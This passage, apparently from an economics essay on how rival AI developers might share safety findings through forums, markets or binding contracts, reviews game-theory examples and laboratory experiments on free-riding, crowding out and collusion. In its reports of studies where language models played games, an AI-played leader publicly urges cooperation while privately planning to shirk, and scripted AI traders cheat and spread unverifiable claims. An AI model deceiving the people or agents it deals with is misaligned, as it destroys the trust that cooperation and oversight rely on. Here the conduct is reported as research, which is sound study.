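If A, B and C have joined, D gains 6 by staying out and only 4.5 by joining, so it stays out, just as a firm excluded from a forum came out ahead at the same *d*. The three members still earn 1 each, and none of them will leave, because a pool of two isn't worth running. The pool therefore stays at three members, and six of the twelve transfers never happen.

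D never signed a contract, so it hasn't broken one. Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson made this objection in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (2000). They argued that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages, because people first decide separately whether to take part and only those who do then bargain. Even perfectly efficient bargaining can't make up for the people who stayed away. They found that outcomes could range from full efficiency to almost complete failure, and that large groups were especially at risk of failure.

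The four firms might not form even a pool of three, since each would prefer to be the one left out. If each has to decide without knowing what the others will do, the balanced outcome is for each to join with a probability of two thirds, at which a firm does equally well by joining or staying out. Fewer than three firms then join about 41% of the time, and on average fewer than five of the twelve possible transfers take place.

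The members could try paying D to join. D needs 1.5 to offset its loss from joining, and the other three would gain 10.5 between them, more than enough to cover the payment. But D would then end up with at least 6 and the others with an average of no more than 4, which gives every firm a reason to wait and be the last to join. The members also can't easily threaten to withhold their findings from D. Once A, B and C bargain as a group, they lose 2.5 and save 3 for each finding they give D, so they would be better off giving D all three for nothing. D would then gain 9 by staying out. A contract that binds only if all four sign would take away D's option of staying out and getting the findings free.

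### Selling what the buyer can't inspect

Even at a *d* of 1.5, B has to know what it's buying. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. In *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, a survey of the economics of trading information, Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) connect this paradox with two other difficulties: information is expensive to produce but almost free to copy, and once one user has it, keeping it from others is costly. They conclude that trade may work only when sophisticated contracts or the seller's reputation support it.

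Arrow's paradox is most severe for warnings. If A tells B that a certain seal fails in the cold, it has given away the whole finding. If it says only that it knows of a serious fault, B can't judge whether the fault affects its own equipment. A fix or a test method is easier to sell, because A can show that it works without explaining how. A and B could hire an independent laboratory to try the fix on B's equipment and report only the result, and payment could depend on that result. A patent also lets the seller reveal an invention and still charge for its use, but a firm can't patent the fact that another company's seal fails.

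James Anton and Dennis Yao showed in 1994 that an inventor without legal protection can sometimes reveal an idea to a buyer and then get paid by threatening to tell the buyer's competitor. This threat is weaker among the four firms. If A also tells C, B loses some advantage over C but gains from C's lower accident risk, and A bears a second disclosure cost. B might well doubt the threat and refuse to pay.

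Reputation may be more reliable. B can buy a finding unseen if a seller who exaggerates will lose future customers, but that depends on buyers telling one another about bad deals, and here the buyers are rivals. Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020), in *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, studied whether competitors pass on such reports. They put 180 people into groups of three investors and six recipients. In each round, an investor could send a recipient up to 10 tokens, which tripled in value on the way, and the recipient decided how many to return. In some groups, investors could tell one another how a recipient had behaved, at a cost that varied at random between 0 and 1 token. In some groups, investors also competed for bonuses of €10 and €5, paid every eight rounds to the highest earners.

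Without competition, the chance to share reports made recipients more trustworthy. Investors' returns were 26 percentage points higher than in groups without that option, and both sides earned over 2 tokens more per round. Competition eliminated almost all of the improvement in returns and made investors about 20 points less likely to share. When a report cost even one token, worth about 10 cents, investors shared only 8.9% of the time. They did return favours, and were 34 points more likely to share if the others had always shared than if they never had.

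This experiment offers some support to both sides of the argument. It shows that a small cost can easily stop unpaid sharing, which is the problem a price would address, although nobody in the experiment could sell a report. It also suggests that competing buyers may not provide the word of mouth that an honest market depends on. A broker or rating body that doesn't compete with the buyers could collect their experiences instead.

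### Resale, and buyers who are also rivals

Suppose A has sold B its finding for 0.75, with *d* still at 1.5. B loses little by passing on another firm's secret and gains 1 for every other firm that becomes safer, so it has good reason to give the finding to C and D. A then loses 0.5 on each of them and ends up 0.75 worse off than if it had never sold. If A expects this, it will ask B for at least 1.5. B could pay up to 3 without losing out, because it gains 1 from each of B, C and D becoming safer. But C and D would gain just as much without paying, so each of the three would prefer another firm to buy the finding.

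Emeric Henry and Carlos Ponce found a similar problem in a 2011 model of an invention that rivals may legally copy. Rivals put off buying the knowledge because they expect it to become cheaper once more than one firm can sell it. The delay gives the inventor a temporary monopoly, which may be a useful reward for inventing. But if the knowledge is a safety finding, accidents can happen while rivals wait.

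The usual remedy is a licence that forbids the buyer from passing the information on. This protects A's income from sales to C and D, and A may refuse to sell without it. But it also stops B from warning a firm that has no contract with A, so a good licence might make an exception for urgent dangers.

Rivalry creates a different problem when a purchase makes the buyer a stronger competitor. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (Hossain and Chen, 2023) models a market in which sellers post fixed prices for data, each buyer chooses what benefits it most, and each purchase may harm the other buyers. In the paper's worst case, each buyer picks a dataset that gives it a gain of 1 but reduces the other buyers' combined gain by 1, so all of them end up with no net gain. If they had all chosen slightly less valuable datasets that did no harm, each would have kept almost the full gain.

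Their remedy is to charge each buyer for the harm its purchase causes, minus compensation for the harm it suffers from others. The charges add up to zero across all buyers, so the platform that runs the market makes no profit from them. If the platform estimates the harms correctly and charges for them in full, buyers' own choices produce the best total result. These charges could help with alignment techniques that also make a model more useful, since licensing one may harm firms outside the deal more than the added safety benefits them.

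For a finding that only improves safety, the charge would become a subsidy. When B buys A's finding, C and D gain 1 each, so a platform could collect 1 from each of them and give B the total of 2. B could then pay A up to 3, making a sale possible at any *d* up to 4. But a platform can collect only from its members, and when *d* is 2.5, a firm would gain more by leaving, for the same reason that D stayed out of the pool.

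### Swapping without money

Firms that can't agree on a price might exchange one finding for another. In the example, a swap between A and B gives each firm 1 from its own improved safety and 1 from the other's, at a cost of *d*, so it is worthwhile when *d* is below 2, the same limit as for a sale. *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities* (Yang and Kandasamy, 2026) observes that companies are often readier to cross-license than to buy when the value of a patent or program is uncertain. But a swap requires each side to have something the other lacks, so a careless firm with no findings to offer would get nothing, though it may need help most.

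Yang and Kandasamy work out how a planner, such as the administrator of a consortium, could arrange swaps among rivals. In their model, a firm gains 1 for each item it holds and loses a fraction of 1 for each item a rival holds, with a larger fraction for closer rivals. When two firms swap, both gain, but every other competitor loses. After enough swaps, everyone may be worse off than at the start, even though each swap benefited the two firms that made it. Yang and Kandasamy therefore ask whether a firm is better off joining than staying out while the others trade. They don't compare its position with the one it had before any trading began, because no arrangement could guarantee an improvement on that without blocking other firms' deals.

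If the planner simply proposes swaps until no pair can gain from another, firms have reasons to refuse good offers. A firm may turn down a close rival in the hope of trading the same item later with a more distant one. It may also refuse a common item in the hope of getting a rare one from the same partner. The planner can remove the first reason by arranging swaps between the least competitive pairs first. It can remove the second by rearranging swaps already planned when this would make more swaps possible. With these changes, a firm does best to accept every proposal if the others do too, no firm loses by joining, and no worthwhile swap between two firms remains.

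The method has two requirements that are hard to meet with safety findings: firms must not pass on what they receive, and the planner must know what each firm holds. Yang and Kandasamy prove that an arrangement that makes every worthwhile swap cannot always get firms to reveal their holdings truthfully. A firm with many items can gain by hiding some, because the planner may then assign it an item it already has and leave a competitor without a swap. They think it is reasonable to assume that the planner knows who holds which patents, which are public, and which datasets, if laboratories have described them in their papers. But often nobody outside a firm knows that an unpublished safety finding exists.

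The model also leaves out the shared harm. When A and B swap safety findings, C and D each gain 2 from the reduced risk, even if they lose business to stronger competitors. If that gain is larger than the loss, the firms may make too few swaps rather than too many.

### What permit markets can show

A permit market avoids the problem of selling information, because a buyer can see what a permit allows. *Externalities and Corrective Policies in Experimental Markets* (Plott, 1983) tested such a market in the laboratory. Each market had six buyers and six sellers, and every trade reduced the earnings of everyone in the market. Without a policy, theory predicted 24 trades per round, while 13 would have been best for the group.

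In two sessions without any policy, the markets settled at about 24 trades, at prices within about two cents of the prediction. The participants knew that each trade hurt the others, but this made no perceptible difference to what they did. A tax equal to the harm brought trade down to 13 or 14 by the final round. A limit of 13 trades also worked, but people rushed to trade before the limit was reached, and chance decided who got to trade. In two other sessions, Plott divided 13 licences among the buyers and sellers, who could trade them in a separate market. A seller needed one licence for each sale. By the end, the markets were at or close to 13 trades, and licences sold for about 32 or 33 cents, compared with a predicted 35 or 36.

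The results support the claim that people can trade rights to do harm at sensible prices, but two sessions per policy are too few to show which policy is best. Many participants in the licence markets had also traded in earlier experiments, while everyone else was new to it. More importantly, the experimenter knew the best total and enforced it. No one sets the amount of sharing in a market for safety findings, so the sessions without a policy are the right comparison. People in those sessions made every trade that profited them and ignored the effect on others. The same indifference in an information market would lead firms to turn down sales that would help outsiders.

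### Whether trade weakens concern for others

Some critics think markets reduce people's concern for others, as well as failing to draw on it. The best-known evidence comes from Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which German students could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse be killed. The mice were surplus animals that would have died without the experiment, and the researchers paid for the care of those that students saved. When students decided alone, about 46% let the mouse die for €10. In another version, a seller responsible for a mouse bargained with a buyer, and the mouse died if they made a deal. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers, the figure was about 76%. Falk and Szech suggested that this was because traders share the guilt with a partner, see others trading too, and become absorbed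 in bargaining.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir disputed this explanation in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). In the original experiment, traders made repeated decisions, while people who decided alone made only one. When the researchers also let people decide alone repeatedly, their moral behaviour declined too, which suggests that repetition rather than trade caused the decline.

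Other experiments suggest that markets don't destroy concern for outsiders, though they may weaken it modestly. Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) let participants trade a cheap product that harmed a third party or a more expensive one that didn't. Many buyers in Switzerland kept paying extra for the harmless product, even when competition between sellers increased. But in Switzerland and China, buyers showed less concern for the third party than people who made a similar choice outside a market. Matthias Sutter and colleagues (2020) found that people traded less when trade harmed somebody else, and warned that prices can be a poor guide to this restraint.

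A mouse died whenever Falk and Szech's traders reached a deal, whereas outsiders become safer when A sells B a finding. A loss of concern would therefore matter mainly for findings that firms would otherwise have shared out of goodwill. Payment itself might also discourage such gifts. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Similarly, a firm with a *d* of 0.5 would give a rival its finding if there were no market, but may hold out for a price once rivals are willing to pay. If the two firms can't agree on a price, the market will have prevented a transfer that would otherwise have happened.

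## The case for both, and the experiments that compare them

Talk can reach every firm but binds none of them, whereas a contract binds only the firms that sign it, and the others can benefit without signing. Supporters of a combined arrangement want firms to agree on the terms together, as in a forum, and then enforce them, as in a market.

No published experiment appears to compare all four arrangements with people playing rival firms that hold safety findings, though an unpublished thesis or a trial registry may contain one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) comes closest in subject. Participants played companies racing to develop a technology and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The experiment varied a company's own maximum risk of a setback (10%, 60% or 90%), but not what the two companies could tell or sell each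 other. The evidence on combining talk and trade therefore comes from theory and from experiments on other subjects in which people talked and traded.

### A contract that binds only if everyone signs

When *d* is 2.5 in the four-firm example, an ordinary sharing pool stops at three members because D gains 6 by staying out, which is more than it would gain by joining. If the contract takes effect only when all four firms sign, D gains 4.5 by signing and nothing by refusing. Signing is also safe because, if another firm refuses, the contract lapses before anyone has given anything away. The same reasoning works for any *d* between 1 and 4, with each firm gaining 12 − 3*d*.

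Talk is useful here because somebody has to propose the terms, decide which findings they cover and convince each firm that the others will sign. A firm that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing and may not bother.

A firm that goes first and hopes the rest will follow achieves much less than all the firms acting together. In the four-firm example, a firm that shares alone makes three of the twelve possible transfers and so achieves a quarter of the possible reduction in harm. Gan gets a similar figure for an AI laboratory that limits its research alone. If one laboratory in the model cuts the share of its resources that goes to research from 50% to 0.06%, the level that would be best for the laboratories as a group, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%. The chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If every laboratory made the same cut, it would fall to 6%, so acting alone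 achieves about 27% of the possible gain.

The all-must-sign contract works only if D believes that the others won't share with one another if it refuses to sign. At a *d* of 2.5, D has reason to doubt that, because A, B and C can still gain 1 each by signing a new contract among themselves, and D then gets its 6 without signing. When *d* is between 3 and 4, the three would have no reason to go on without D, since each would avoid 6 in losses but pay at least 6. Oddly, this means the all-must-sign contract is easier to sustain when each finding costs more to share.

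People may also turn down the smaller deal out of resentment. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let groups set up an institution to punish members who failed to contribute to a common fund. In theory, only some players would join, but players were often unwilling to set up an institution that let others free-ride, and most of those they did set up included everyone. A company's board might be less willing than these players to give up a profit out of resentment.

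A second difficulty is that every firm has a veto. Suppose A, B and C each have a *d* of 2 but D has a *d* of 4.5. Under equal terms, D would lose 1.5 by signing, so it refuses, and each of the others misses a gain of 6. They could make up D's loss by paying it 0.5 each, but firms with a low *d* would then claim a high one to get paid too. Fixed terms remove this reason to lie, but they also rule out some deals that would have benefited everyone.

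Even a signed contract can be enforced only where someone can check whether the firms complied. If A hides a finding that no one else suspects, a court can't order A to hand it over. The firms would need to let an auditor look at test records, or agree to share every result from a particular set of tests, so that a missing result would be noticed.

An experimenter could use the example to test the four arrangements directly. The table shows the total expected harm in a round if firms meet once, know one another's costs and care only about their own payoffs.

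| *d* | No arrangement | Talk only | Sales between pairs | Talk and an all-must-sign contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1.5 | 128 | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| 2.5 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 32 |
| 5 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |

The result would depend largely on the choice of *d*. An experimenter who tested only 1.5 might conclude that talk adds nothing to a market, and one who tested only 5 that nothing works. At 0.5, firms should share without any arrangement, so if harm rose when the experimenter introduced a market, payment had probably displaced free sharing. Real people would almost certainly share more under talk alone than the table predicts, as they have in other experiments, but it is unclear whether they would share enough to make the contract unnecessary.

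### Whether rules and payments drive out goodwill

Combining the two arrangements could weaken the goodwill that makes talk work, an effect economists call crowding out. Once a contract sets out what forum members owe each other, those who used to share freely may do only what it requires.

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999), in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, report the best-known experiment on crowding out by a rule. They ran it in three Colombian villages, mostly with people who had less than six years of schooling. According to EconPort's *A Crowding out Experiment in Rural Colombia*, participants decided how much time to spend collecting firewood from a nearby forest, knowing that this would damage the local water supply through soil erosion and, in coastal villages where people cut mangroves, reduce the number of fish.

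The researchers then imposed a weakly enforced limit, with about a one-in-sixteen chance that an inspector would check a given participant in a given round. People who faced the limit became more selfish, so it failed to leave everyone better off, contrary to the prediction of standard theory. Groups that had no limit but could talk between rounds did better.

The villagers faced an order from outside, whereas firms would write their own contract. *Endogenous vs. exogenous regulations in the commons* tested whether that matters by comparing groups that chose their own rules with groups that had identical rules imposed on them. Both took the same amount from the shared resource. Groups under weak outside rules also behaved no differently from groups with no rules, so the rules did not crowd out goodwill. Groups that chose their rules and could talk did behave differently from groups that had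 rules imposed on them and could not talk. Talk is the likelier cause, since choosing the rules had made no difference by itself.

The two experiments may disagree because villagers who depend on a real forest start with more goodwill than laboratory participants do, and so have more of it to lose. Both suggest that talk is more useful than a weak rule. A contract that requires firms to disclose safety information, but that nobody checks, could be worse than an honest conversation if firms come to treat the written minimum as all they owe.

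Neither experiment paid anyone to cooperate. Andrew Reeson and John Tisdell came closer in 2010 with a competitive tender, in which people bid for payments to contribute to a public good, and they found crowding out. If firms behave like the students in the Swiss experiment on sharing knowledge, they would give away few expensive findings even without a market, so the main risk of payment is that they would give away fewer of the findings that cost little to share. A combined arrangement could keep gifts and payments separate by having firms share warnings for free in the forum and use contracts only for fixes and methods they would not give away.

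### When traders can talk to one another

Talk can make a market better informed. In *Let's chat... When communication promotes efficiency in experimental asset markets*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2020) gave twelve traders an asset worth 50, 240 or 490 units of play money. They ruled out one wrong value for half the traders and the other wrong value for the rest, so the group together had enough information to identify the true value. In some sessions, traders had a minute before trading to send one another the messages "Not 50", "Not 240" or "Not 490", and they could lie.

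Average prices were 57% away from the true value without messages and 19% away with them. Traders who passed on a clue gave up an advantage, because one trader's gain was another's loss, yet more than 80% of messages were informative. Corgnet and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of lying and of looking like liars.

A simple reputation score helped keep the messages honest. Traders could block anyone they distrusted, and each trader's score, which everyone could see, was the share of other traders who had not blocked them. When the researchers removed the blocking and the scores, misleading messages rose from 12.3% to 21.9% per trader. Traders who misled others more also earned more, whereas they had earned less when the scores were in place. Prices were still more accurate than when traders could not send messages at all.

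In Corgnet and colleagues' experiment, traders exchanged an asset rather than the clues themselves, and mispricing harmed no outsiders. The traders also had little at stake, since each unit of play money was worth a tenth of a cent, while a firm with a *d* of 2.5 gives up far more. The result is most useful for the narrower problem that buyers can't inspect a finding before they pay for it. A platform could let buyers mark sellers as unreliable and publish the totals automatically. Since even a small cost can stop competitors from passing on such reports, making reporting easy might matter as much as the score itself.

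Traders who can talk may also rig the market. *Collusion in Auctions for Emission Permits* (Burtraw, Goeree and colleagues, 2009) tested how well three kinds of auction resisted this. Two used sealed bids, with winners paying their own bids in one and a common price in the other. The third was a clock auction, in which the price rose step by step. The sealed-bid auctions raised more money than the clock auction, whether or not bidders could talk openly. According to the paper, the clock auction was easier to rig because bidders moved in sequence and could concentrate on one thing at a time. The risk that talk will lead to collusion therefore depends partly on the auction's rules.

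Proeger, Meub and Bizer (2017), in *The role of communication on an experimental market for tradable development rights*, studied tradable permits to build on land, which some governments have considered as a way to contain urban sprawl. Talk lowered auction prices, so participants paid the auctioneer less, but they did not sustain any collusion. An information market has no equivalent of the cap on building, which would protect the land whatever the price of permits. If sellers in the four-firm example fixed the price of a finding above 1, no firm would buy it, and the accidents it could have prevented would remain just as likely.

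The four firms have little reason to rig prices in this way, since each buys as many findings as it sells. Firms have more reason to do so when a few of them do most of the research and the rest only buy. The buyers could then agree to pay as little as possible, which would save them money now but give the sellers less reason to look for new findings.

Michał Krawczyk and colleagues found both effects of talk in one experiment, *Buying Spatially-Coordinated Ecosystem Services* (2016). Participants played forest owners who offered to protect plots for a fee, and the buyer wanted neighbouring plots that formed a wildlife corridor. Chat helped owners coordinate their offers into a corridor, but it also seemed to help the owners of the most valuable plots keep their prices high. These effects cancelled out, so the buyer got about as much conservation for its money as it did without chat. A buyer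 of safety findings might face the same problem if several sellers each held part of a fix.

Talk has also helped where an incentive worked only if firms cooperated. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016) tested a tax on pollution that depends on the total emissions of a group of firms. The standard version charges each firm for all the harm the group does, which is expensive. They divided the tax by the number of firms, which left the group with enough reason to cut emissions but a firm acting alone with too little. The four firms at a *d* of 2.5 are in much the same position. The polluters reduced their emissions when they could talk for free, but reduced them less when talking cost them money, even if they had voted on whether to pay for it. A real forum requires staff time and lawyers, so results from free chat may overstate how much it would help.

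Traders who compete may also talk less openly. Lakkanige, Cooley-Russ and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Risk during Online Bartering Interactions*, had 109 people barter goods in the video game Minecraft, with both a public chat and private messages. Players sent an average of 23.5% of their messages privately when only the highest scorer in each game could earn a bonus, compared with 10.4% when everyone earned the bonus if all reached a target. Competitors also took longer to accept a trade, averaging 27 seconds rather than 19. Firms in a forum attached to a market might likewise share their best information privately with likely partners, and so lose the forum's advantage of reaching every firm at once. The players always had both channels, so the experiment can't show whether they would have traded better or worse without them.

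### Talking and trading under a shared threat

The Port of Mars game combines talk, trade and a shared danger. Five players live in a settlement on Mars and compete to score the most points. In each round, a player has ten blocks of time to spend on the settlement's upkeep or on personal goals. The settlement starts with a health of 100, and everybody loses if it reaches zero. Wear lowers health by 25 each round, and each block spent on upkeep restores 1, so five blocks from every player would offset the wear. Accidents such as dust storms and crop failures can lower health further, and players don't know in advance what kinds of accident can happen.

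Players can chat as a group throughout, but they make their spending decisions in secret. They also have to trade, because scoring requires combinations of cards and each player can earn only three of the five types. Some cards give a player points but damage the settlement.

Most groups avoided collapse in *Keeping up shared infrastructure on a port of mars*, a pilot study with a card version of the game. Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues later ran an online version with 205 students at Arizona State University (*Collective Action within an Environment of Unknown Unknowns*). Only 15 of the 41 groups survived, so being able to talk and trade was not enough by itself.

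The researchers left out eight games in which software had replaced a player who dropped out, and compared the other 33. Groups that survived wrote 10.5% more per round than groups that failed, and 32.2% more in rounds with serious accidents, but the tone of their messages did not differ. In one exchange, a player worked out that seven blocks each would come to only 35 and suggested eight. The difference in the amount of chat doesn't prove that talking kept the settlements alive, because every group could chat, and groups may talk more because they are doing well and still have something to save. Members of surviving groups also cared somewhat more about other people's payoffs, according to a questionnaire they filled in before playing.

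In the surviving groups, the winners tended to be more self-interested than the other players and to write more of the early messages. A player can gain by persuading the others to look after the settlement. A firm in a safety forum could similarly urge its rivals to spend more on safety than it does.

Janssen and colleagues used the same rules for every group, so their results can't separate the effect of talk from that of trade. The trades also served the players' private goals and didn't directly help the settlement, whereas a firm reduces the common danger each time it sells a safety finding.

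Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) did vary communication in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, but a language model played all five roles. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released in 2024, and told each player how much it cared about the others, on a scale from competitive to altruistic. The players could trade in both versions of the experiment, but they could communicate in only one, where they held a planning meeting every round.

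With meetings, 81% of groups survived, compared with 71% without them. Every type of player spent less on upkeep without meetings. That reduction was statistically significant for three of the five types, but Slumbers and colleagues don't report a significance test for survival. Even with 100 games in each version, a gap of ten percentage points would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

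The simulated players also differed from people. Far more of their groups survived than did groups of students in the online games. Slumbers and colleagues think this may reflect the model's built-in tendency to be helpful, which their instructions could not override. When they gave the model four personality types from the original card game, the simulated types ranked in the same order as the human ones by how often they used the damaging cards. But people of all four types had spent similar amounts on upkeep, about 50 blocks over a game, while the simulated types spent between 13 and 34. The simulation is therefore a reasonable source of ideas for experiments with people, but weak evidence about firms.

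The study illustrates how talk can mislead. In one game, the researchers made a competitive player the leader. That player told the others that the settlement's health came first, but privately planned to contribute as little as possible. Yet groups survived most often when everyone knew who the leader was, in about 83% of games, compared with about 67% when only the leader knew or only the others did. A recognised chair may help a forum coordinate even if some chairs are insincere.

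### What enforcement adds to a market that already has talk

Slumbers and colleagues allowed trade but removed talk. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) allowed both and added different ways to enforce deals. Their traders were 18 copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3, each producing one of three goods and needing the other two. They instructed each trader to care only about its own total payoff. Traders could send public and private messages in every version, and either side of a swap could take the other's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added up to 16 agents programmed to cheat.

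The best results came from a neutral mediator that charged no fee. Traders voted on its rules, and if both sides of a swap chose to use it, neither could cheat. This is the all-must-sign contract on a small scale, since neither trader is bound until both commit. Honest traders earned an average total of 1,556 with the mediator and 1,209 with talk alone. As more cheats arrived, honest traders' earnings per block of 50 rounds rose from 359 to 407 with the mediator and fell from 318 to 283 with talk alone.

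Ordinary contracts did worse than talk alone, at 1,130. Traders had to propose, review and sign each contract, and a trader who broke one paid the victim 6, twice the value of a traded unit. They completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they relied on talk, and broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due. Public reputation scores and two ways of punishing cheats at a cost to the accuser also did worse than talk alone. Ng and Shen note that contracts worked well in earlier tests of language models on simpler games. The extra steps seem to have been the problem in a busy market, which counts in favour of one standing agreement over a separate negotiation for every finding.

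Talk also let hostile traders do damage. In a second set of runs, the most effective attackers mentioned real trades and added claims about motive that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. They also flooded the market with false offers. Honest traders' earnings fell by 13.3%, and in one 50-round stretch they traded with one another 28.5% less. A rival trying to weaken a safety exchange could spread similar doubts about the quality of another firm's findings.

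Ng and Shen ran each version only once, so chance may account for some of these differences. Their first attempt at a cleverer attacker raised honest traders' earnings by 14%, which they attribute to the extra trading the attacker created. The increase could as easily be ordinary variation between runs, and the mediator's lead over talk alone was only 29%. The traders also faced no common danger beyond the risk that trade would break down.

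The table sets out what each of the main experiments changed.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What every group had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janssen and colleagues | Nothing | Chat and trade | 15 of 41 groups survived; survivors wrote 10.5% more |
| Slumbers and colleagues (language models) | Planning meetings | Trade | Survival 81% with meetings, 71% without |
| Corgnet and colleagues | Messages before trading | A market | Price error 19% with messages and scores, 57% without messages |
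| Ng and Shen (language models) | Ways to enforce deals | Talk and trade | Earnings 1,556 with a mediator, 1,209 with talk alone, 1,130 with contracts |
| Proeger and colleagues | Talk | Permit trading | Lower auction prices, no lasting collusion |
| Sarr and colleagues | Free or costly talk | A tax on group emissions | Emissions fell with free talk, and fell less with costly talk |
| Krawczyk and colleagues | Chat between sellers | Payments for conservation | Better coordination but higher prices, with no net gain |

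Most of these experiments add talk to a market or to some other financial incentive. Firms that already meet in a safety forum must instead decide whether to add a market to their talks. None of the experiments compares a group that can only talk with one that can talk and trade.

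## Does talk about safety become collusion?

A forum or market for safety information puts rivals in regular contact, while their customers rely on them to compete over prices, products and release dates. Supporters of sharing think firms can limit that contact to safety. Critics expect it to extend to those other matters, so that the safety findings come with higher prices or slower progress for customers. This disagreement comes before the choice between talk and trade, because a government that expects collusion may allow neither.

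Some collusion might be worth tolerating. When *d* is 2.5, full sharing among the four firms cuts expected harm by 96 a round and weakens their competitive position by 30, a net gain of 66. Collusion would have to do more than 66 units of damage a round to outweigh that. But the people who avoid accidents may not be the customers who pay the higher prices caused by collusion.

### How cooperation on safety could spread

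The threat to stop cooperating that keeps firms sharing safety information can also keep prices high. Suppose *d* is 2.5 and each firm gives the next round 60% of the weight it gives this one. A firm that withholds its findings gains 4.5 at once but loses future gains worth 6.75 when the others stop sharing. Now suppose the firms could also fix prices. Each would earn an extra 2 a round, but could gain a further 4 at once by undercutting the rest. The price agreement would fail by itself, because undercutting gains a firm 4 and loses it future profit worth only 3. If the firms treat any breach as the end of both arrangements, a firm that cheats on both gains 8.5 and loses 9.75, so both arrangements hold. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston set out the general argument for firms that meet in several markets in 1990.

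Competition can also weaken without any agreement. Some safety information reveals commercial facts, such as what a safeguard costs to run. Economists have studied when rivals gain by disclosing facts about costs or demand and then competing as usual. They assume that each firm chooses its disclosure policy before it learns the facts.

In a simple example, two firms each choose how much to produce, and the market price is 100 minus their combined output. B's cost is 25 a unit, and A's is equally likely to be 10 or 40. If A keeps its cost secret, B always makes 25 units. If A discloses it, B makes 20 when A's cost is low and 30 when it is high. A gains more when B makes less than it loses when B makes more, because A sells more when its cost is low. A's average profit rises from 681 to 725, and B's from 625 to 650. Customers lose about 16 on average, measured by the gap between the most they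 would have paid and what they do pay, but the firms' combined gain is larger than that loss.

Xavier Vives (1984) and Esther Gal-Or (1985 and 1986) found that whether a firm benefits from sharing information with a rival that sells a close substitute depends on how the two compete and what the information is about.

| What firms choose | A firm's own costs | Demand facing every firm |
|---|---|---|
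| How much to produce | Disclose | Conceal |
| What price to charge | Conceal | Disclose |

A firm that competes on quantity conceals good news about demand because the news would lead its rival to produce more. Michael Raith showed in 1996 that one general model could account for the seemingly contradictory results on when competitors share information. A safety exchange can avoid most of the problem by removing commercial details, which is easy for a fault report but harder for a test schedule that shows when a rival's next product will be ready.

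Rivals can also collude over safety itself. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million over an agreement with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, and they agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a royalty-free patent-sharing agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting they had done so.

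The harm in those cases fell mostly on outsiders, so the carmakers gained little by reducing it unless customers or regulators rewarded the cleanest car. The same could happen with AI if buyers begin to favour the safest model. Each developer would then have a reason to outdo the others, and a safety forum would be a convenient place to agree not to compete on safety.

### What laboratory markets show

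Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) had groups of two, four, six or eight sellers set prices repeatedly for identical goods, with and without a chat. Talking raised profits in groups of every size, but most in the medium-sized ones. Pairs had less to gain because they often kept prices high without talking. Prices also stayed high after the researchers switched off the chat, so a forum that meets only twice a year could still affect prices between meetings.

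The effect of talk on prices depends heavily on what people talk about. Freitag, Roux and Thöni (2021) studied sellers who met in several markets and could profit by dividing them up. Prices rose only slightly when the sellers could exchange verifiable information about past conduct, but rose substantially when they could exchange unverifiable messages about what they planned to do. This favours exchanging test results and incident reports over holding a meeting where executives discuss their intentions. But a promise to share findings is also a message about future conduct, so a forum can't exclude such messages altogether.

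Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, tested whether agreeing to meet matters in addition to what people say. They put 453 participants into groups of three, with two acting as firms and the third as a competition authority. The firms set prices between 0 and 10 for ten rounds, said whether they wanted to chat, and then set prices for ten more. In some groups the chat opened regardless of their answers, and in some of these each firm also saw the other's answer. The table gives average prices in the last ten rounds for groups where the chat always opened.

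| Both firms wanted to chat | Each saw the other's answer | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8.84 |
| Yes | No | 7.47 |
| No | Yes | 5.24 |
| No | No | 7.28 |

When a refusal kept the chat closed, prices averaged between 5.5 and 5.8, so an open refusal removed the effect of talking even though the firms could still talk. The evidence that an open acceptance raises prices further is weaker, since it rests on 17 pairs. Andres and Bruttel also used software to sort the conversations and found that talk raised prices only when it was explicit about them. This comparison can't rule out that the pairs who spoke explicitly were already keener to collude. Still, a member who objects aloud when a safety meeting turns to prices may protect competition better than a rule in the forum's handbook.

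None of these participants had a legitimate reason to cooperate, but those in *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) did. Across eight versions of the experiment, 580 people set prices in one market and then in a second, unrelated one. In some versions they could make a binding price agreement in the first market, and nearly all chose the highest price available. They could never discuss the second market. Prices there ran from 52 to 70, and theory predicted 52 for sellers who met once and cared only about profit.

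| Sellers | Second-market price without agreements | With binding agreements in the first market |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with a new rival each round | 53.45 | 55.30 |
| Three, with new rivals each round | 52.28 | 52.32 |
| Two, with the same rival throughout | 60.18 | 60.45 |

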